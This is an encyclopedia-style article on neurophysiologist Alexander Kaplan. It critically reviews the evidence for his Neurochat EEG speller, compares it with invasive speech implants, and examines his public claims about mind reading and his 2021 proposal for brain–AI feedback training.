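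The starting figures look doubtful. The comparison group's averages for the separate parts of the test add up to 26.8 points, but its average total is given as 20.9. Without the memory item, which the test does not normally score, they still add up to 22.5. The article also reports exactly the same averages as the 2020 trial, 4.3 words and 21.4 characters a session, even though the patients were different and began with shorter words. The patients knew which treatment they were receiving, and the comparison group had no equivalent extra activity. The trial is better designed than its predecessor, but it is not good evidence that the interface restores attention.

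A study of older people gives even less support. In *Study of the effectiveness of training using the “NeuroChat” brain–computer interface*, Zakharova, Karunin and colleagues (2022) studied 41 hospital patients aged 55 to 89. The groups differed significantly on a test of memory for words, but the significant improvement in general cognitive score was in the control group. The benefit did not depend on how many sessions people had attended. These results do not justify Zakharova and colleagues' conclusion that the training had a positive effect.

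### Comparison with implants

In September 2026, Кузнецова–Фантони reported in N+1's *Мозговой имплантат помог воспроизвести речь и жесты парализованных людей* on a speech implant that Edward Chang's group at the University of California, San Francisco, had described in *Nature Neuroscience*. Two paralysed people had electrodes placed over the part of the brain that handles movement and bodily sensation. Neural networks turned the signals from attempted speech into text and those from attempted gestures into the movements of an animated figure. The system correctly recognised 75% of one participant's speech and 85% of their gestures, and all of the other participant's speech and gestures.

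These percentages are not comparable with Neurochat's 92%, because the implant recognised attempted speech and gestures from a limited set, while Neurochat picked single letters from a grid. The more important difference is that an implant user tries to speak or gesture and the computer responds, whereas a Neurochat user has to wait for eleven or so flashes.

Implants allow much faster communication than Neurochat. A 2024 review by Mokienko, *Invasive Brain–Computer Interfaces*, reports rates of 62 and 78 words a minute for reconstructed speech and 90 characters a minute for typing. That typing rate is almost sixty times the rate in the Neurochat trial. But Mokienko counts only about 50 published cases of people with such implants in 25 years, and long-term safety is known for only a few dozen patients.

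One of those cases suggests that slow typing can still be valuable. A woman with ALS had an early implant with few electrodes, which took 33 to 52 seconds per letter, about the same as Neurochat. As she lost control of her eyes, she replaced her gaze tracker with the implant for everyday communication. No one has yet shown that Neurochat can help someone in her position. For people who can direct their eyes, Neurochat has to compete with gaze trackers and other aids that need no gel. Another of Mokienko's patients typed 14 words a minute with such an aid before she received an implant.

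Language models are one way to narrow the gap without surgery. SecurityLab's *Тело обречено молчать, разум ещё может говорить* (2026) describes ChatBCI-Assist, a P300 system that uses a language model to help people with ALS produce full messages. When each selection takes half a minute, predicting the rest of a word or sentence may save far more time than slightly improving the classifier.

### Trials, sales and present status

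In October 2017, Savankova (2017) reported in *Made in Russia* that Neurochat prototypes were ready for clinical trials at Samara's medical university and that industrial production would begin at the end of 2018. By February 2019, the planned start of production had moved to the middle of that year. *Application of Neurochat Neuro-interface Set for Socialization of Patients with Speech Impairments* (2018), a poster by Zavalishina, Zimina and colleagues including Kaplan, Galkina and Luzhin, described a pilot study with speech-impaired patients.

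In July 2019 NR Times reported that Neurochat's users were around 150 patients in Russian rehabilitation centres and 100 people at home, figures that apparently came from the company. The business seems to have remained small. Craft lists the company as active and gives its 2022 revenue as 2.8 million roubles, a little over £30,000 at that year's average exchange rate. An undated page by the developer Neurotrend, *In a new episode on the Russia Today Espanol channel*, promotes Neurochat for rehabilitation and brain training and mentions plans to expand into the Middle East, North Africa and Latin America. It is unclear whether Russia has registered the system as a medical device, what it costs, or how many people have used it since 2019.

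## What does he tell the public about the brain and artificial intelligence?

Kaplan was explaining mental typing to the public six years before the Neurochat project began. His early pieces are mostly about what such devices could do. Later he spent more time explaining why a computer cannot read thoughts. In 2021 he proposed that people and AI systems learn to communicate by training each other.

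### The "brain telegraph"

In *Управление «силой мысли»*, published in the journal *School Technologies* in 2010, Kaplan asks why evolution never gave people a way to send their thoughts directly into the world. He answers that nothing could have received them. Now people work with buttons and keyboards, and machines that respond to electrical signals can act as the receiver.

Kaplan presents the history of BCIs as the invention of a "brain telegraph", a good comparison for general readers because a telegraph carries only what the sender decides to send. In the 1960s the American professor Joe Kamiya found that people who watched their own EEG on a screen could learn to change it, for instance by thinking of something bright or imagining that their hands were warm. Two distinguishable changes would be enough for Morse code, but the changes were so small and variable that even specialists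 struggled to see them. The telegraph became possible only with desktop computers. Even then, Kaplan writes, a person could learn to produce only two, three or four kinds of change.

The essay also promoted InnovaTech, a company that had grown out of Kaplan's research group at the university. He signed the essay as a professor and as the company's director of science and technology. He described its typing device and what he called the world's first picture puzzle that players assembled through EEG commands. The company was working on ways to connect most well-known computer games to a BCI.

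Kaplan wrote that people might become addicted to neurogames, but that scientists considered the danger small. He explained that these games would reward concentration and moderate relaxation, whereas ordinary shooting and racing games reward fast hands. This is not very reassuring, since a game can be habit-forming whatever skill it rewards. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that neurogames might help rehabilitate autistic children and treat Alzheimer's disease.

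A year later, Programmer Magazine asked him whether the Russian military was interested in BCIs. He said he did not know, but thought they could help prevent terrorism and antisocial behaviour, because they work with intentions that show up in the EEG. This claim went well beyond the telegraph, because a speller relies on the user to cooperate by attending to a letter, and someone planning a crime has every reason not to cooperate.

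### Why a computer cannot simply read thoughts

Kaplan was more sceptical in a January 2012 talk at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, where the philosopher David Dubrovsky was his opponent. In his summary of the talk, he recalls that Descartes thought movements of the pineal gland, a small organ deep in the brain, directed the nerves like a conductor's baton. Kaplan asked whether scientists understood the score any better now that they could record many such batons, from the voltages of single cells to the flow of oxygen.

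Kaplan wrote that the key question for a brain-computer interface was whether each conscious effort could produce its own consistent change in the EEG. He also asked whether the EEG already had an "alphabet" or whether people and machines would have to create one. He later based his proposal for AI on the second possibility.

Kaplan doubted that mind reading was possible even in principle. He agreed with the American neuroscientist John Donoghue that complex information, such as the contents of a book, involves large numbers of cells across wide areas of the brain. Since that means hundreds of millions or billions of cells, Kaplan concluded that no instrument could in practice recover a book from its reader's brain. This doesn't quite follow, because if many cells carry overlapping information, a sample of them may reveal something about the rest, as a poll does for a population. His argument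 is stronger against recovering a complete transcript of someone's thoughts than against making a rough guess between a few alternatives.

Newspapers continued to ask him about the subject. The biology faculty's website lists pieces featuring him in *Izvestia* in February and August 2019, in *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* in May and October 2019, and in the science newspaper *Poisk* in September 2020. *Izvestia*'s headline for the February piece was that computers would learn to read human thoughts. Editors usually write the headlines, and this one is hard to reconcile with what he told another journalist that year.

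Kaplan spoke to the journalist Ermolova (2019) for *Not a head, but a computer*, an article on the science site N+1 that accompanied a science fiction contest. He told her that researchers could recognise no more than a dozen intentions or mental images from the EEG, mostly relaxation, mental effort and imagined movements. Even the best laboratories, he said, could detect an intention to clench the right fist in no more than 80–85% of attempts. A computer would do only slightly better than chance at telling whether a person was imagining a banana or an orange.

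The gap between those two examples is larger than it looks from the percentages. For a choice between two equally likely options, the formula for information per selection gives 0.28 bits at 80% accuracy and 0.39 at 85%. If "slightly better than guessing" means 55%, it gives about 0.007 bits, so the computer would need at least 140 attempts to get as much information as one reliable yes or no provides.

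Kaplan gave Ermolova two reasons why faster computers had not solved the problem. One is that the brain has no fixed code to decipher. When one processor sends data to another, addresses and agreed formats show what the data are for. Signals between nerve cells have no such fixed meaning, because the effect of one cell on another also depends on thousands of other cells and changes from second to second.

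His other reason concerns training. A neural network learns to read number plates because someone shows it many plates and tells it the number on each. Researchers can show a network any amount of brain activity, he said, but they cannot tell it what the activity means. This is too sweeping, because in an experiment researchers can ask a volunteer to imagine a hand movement, or record which key the volunteer presses, and use that as the answer. But the difficulty is real for private thoughts, because only the person knows the right answer and sometimes even they could not put it into words.

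Kaplan also said that EEG interfaces had become no more reliable in over 15 years, despite great progress in algorithms, and inferred that the EEG reflects only a small part of mental activity. Later results partly support him. SecurityLab reports that in Brain2Qwerty, even a modern neural network could not make up for the EEG's poorer signal. However, AiF's *Российские ученые разработали метод считывания мысленных команд* (2026) describes a method from Russia's Southern Federal University for recognising silently spoken words from the EEG. This could add to Kaplan's dozen, but how much depends on how many words the method recognises and how often it gets them right.

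He was more optimistic about sending information into the brain. He saw no theoretical limit on connecting artificial senses to it, including sensors for ultrasound or radioactivity, and pointed out that cochlear implants were already in use. But he thought that electrical stimulation could train the brain only roughly, because it does not use the brain's natural signals. He told Ermolova that the way forward was a new channel with its own language, which both the brain and the computer would have to learn.

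### The 2021 proposal

Two years later, Kaplan (2021) set out how this might work with AI in *Brain-artificial intelligence interfaces*, a plenary report in a Russian journal on intelligent systems. He begins with neuromorphic AI, which is designed to resemble the brain in structure or function. He argues that the essential mechanisms of the brain's intellectual activity are still undiscovered and that there is no general theory of the brain. Natural intelligence also has a subjective picture of reality, and nobody knows how the brain organises that picture or in what formats. Engineers who model AI on the brain can therefore make it only as brain-like as their understanding allows.

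The history of neural networks partly supports this. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) traces the analogy to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each nerve cell as a logic device that is either on or off. Networks built on that idea were based on a very simple model of a cell.

Kaplan proposes that AI should become neuromorphic by learning to communicate with a person, and that copying the brain's structure matters less. The channel would be a new kind of non-invasive BCI, and the training would be a loop:

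1. The person performs some mental act while electrodes record the EEG.
2. The AI guesses which mental act the EEG pattern belongs to.
3. It shows the guess to the person through the ordinary senses, for example on a screen.
4. The person responds, and the AI revises its guess.
5. They repeat this until the guesses converge with what the person is doing. By then, Kaplan expects, both the brain and the machine will remember the exchanges well enough for an acceptable "mutual understanding".

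This deals with two of the problems he described in 2019. The person can tell the network what the activity means, so the researcher does not have to know in advance. The AI's output reaches the person through sight or hearing, so it does not have to imitate the brain's internal signals.

Unlike the calibration of a P300 speller, the loop would let the AI keep learning, and the AI might discover distinctions that nobody had specified. Kaplan does not explain in his abstract how the person would respond. Someone who can speak or press a button could correct the AI directly, but a fully paralysed person could not. The AI could instead use the brain's reaction to an error, which Ermolova lists among the responses that interfaces can already recognise. That reaction would be hard to detect, so some corrections would be wrong.

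### Could the loop work?

Feedback can't teach the AI to tell two thoughts apart if they produce the same EEG at the scalp. It would still be guessing between an imagined banana and an imagined orange after a thousand corrections. The best argument for the feedback loop is that the person is learning too, and might find a way of imagining the two fruits that produces more distinct signals.

Results from Kaplan's own laboratory are mixed. In the colour experiment, people's EEG changed under feedback, though only slowly. Practice did not make players of the moving-ball game significantly more accurate.

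Even if the loop converged, the AI might not have learned to recognise the person's thoughts. A person who thinks of an orange and then sees a banana on the screen is now thinking of a banana, so the AI's next guess may be right only because its last one changed what the person was thinking. The AI could also learn to recognise an eye movement or a tensed muscle that accompanies a thought. For a fair test, researchers would stop the AI's training, hide its guesses from the person, and ask the person to perform mental acts in a random order not given to the AI. They could then compare its accuracy with that of an ordinary classifier trained for the same length of time. Including a second group who saw false guesses during training would help to show whether the exchange itself had made the difference.

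The channel is also very narrow for training a general AI. Perfect recognition of a dozen equally likely mental acts would carry 3.6 bits per exchange. At one exchange every ten seconds, a thousand hours would yield about 160 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. That could be plenty for adapting an interface to one user, but it is very little for learning how a human mind works.

Kaplan's loop might produce a good interface, but successful communication would not make the AI resemble a brain. A shepherd and a dog can learn to understand each other's signals without coming to think alike. Calling the result "neuromorphic" is too loose a use of the word, because a machine could learn to communicate in ways quite unlike a brain's.

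It is unclear whether Kaplan ever built the loop, which he describes in the future tense. Math-Net.Ru lists no later paper of his, but a mathematics database could easily miss a neurophysiology experiment. ChatBCI-Assist, which SecurityLab reported on in November 2026, also connects an AI model to a person's EEG. But a language model learns language from text, whereas Kaplan wanted the AI to learn from the exchange with a brain.

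### How brain-like are artificial networks?

A weak point in Kaplan's argument about resemblance is his assumption that a network can be like the brain only to the extent that its designers understand the brain. A network can also come to resemble the brain without anyone planning it, just by learning a similar task. Over the past decade, neuroscientists have found that networks trained to recognise objects in pictures often respond in ways that predict the activity of nerve cells in the visual system.

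A team led by Kohitij Kar at York University in Canada tested how far this resemblance goes. Internetua's *ШІ виявився не таким схожим на людський мозок, як вважали вчені* (2026) reports the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Researchers usually test whether the activity of a network's units can predict how a nerve cell will respond to a picture. Kar's team also used recordings from nerve cells to predict the activity of the units, a method they call reverse predictivity.

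The direction of prediction matters. Suppose a group of nerve cells responds only to an object's shape, while a network has some units for shape and others for fine texture. The shape units will predict the cells' responses very well, so the network will look like the brain on the usual test. But the cells' responses carry no information about texture, so they can't predict the texture units.

The team used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images of ten kinds of object, including bears, faces, cars and chairs. They added 300 images of the same objects in other styles, such as outline drawings. The networks predicted the nerve cells' activity fairly well, but the cells' activity predicted many of the networks' internal features much less accurately.

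The researchers recorded only some of the brain's cells, so the missing features might be in the others. However, they did not find the same asymmetry when they compared nerve cells from different brains, even though those recordings were also incomplete. This makes it less likely that sampling explains the result, but the features could still be in a region that the team did not record.

Kar concluded that AI can reproduce some of the brain's results through internal mechanisms that the brain probably does not use. In Futuro's *Штучний інтелект, можливо, працює не так, як людський мозок* (2026), he notes that people often call these systems "brain-like" because they predict activity in the areas that recognise objects. His study supports Kaplan's general caution about the word, but not Kaplan's claim that understanding sets the limit, because the networks had acquired a partial resemblance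 through training. People need better understanding and better tests to find out how deep such a resemblance goes. The study was about vision, so it cannot show how closely language models resemble the parts of the brain that handle language.

Kaplan's argument is about whether AI resembles the brain. It doesn't limit what machines can do, because a system can solve a problem by a method that no brain uses. Alexander Kugaevskikh, who runs a master's programme in AI at ITMO University in St Petersburg, said in RT's *Учёный Кугаевских: нейросети имеют мало общего с мозгом* (2026) that the most successful networks have little in common with the structure of the brain. AI systems solved very hard problems in 2026, which doesn't refute Kaplan but does weaken any practical case for neuromorphic AI that assumes machines must copy the brain to become more capable.

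### Benefits and dangers

Kaplan expects AI to benefit people mainly by helping the brain they already have. He told Ermolova that the main task of neurotechnology was to keep the brain healthy into old age, because illness often damages memory and attention just when people have the most knowledge and professional experience. He said that people were far from exhausting the brain's natural potential and that AI could help them realise it without implanted electronics. He did not explain how AI would do this or how to measure the unused potential, so his remark is better read as a hope than as a forecast.

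He says much less about danger. In the 2010 essay he considers addiction to neurogames, which has little to do with AI. He does not discuss AI safety or regulation in that essay, his 2011 and 2012 remarks, the interview with Ermolova or the abstract of his 2021 report. In 2026 he was still lecturing and giving interviews, including one about his research on Buddhist monks.
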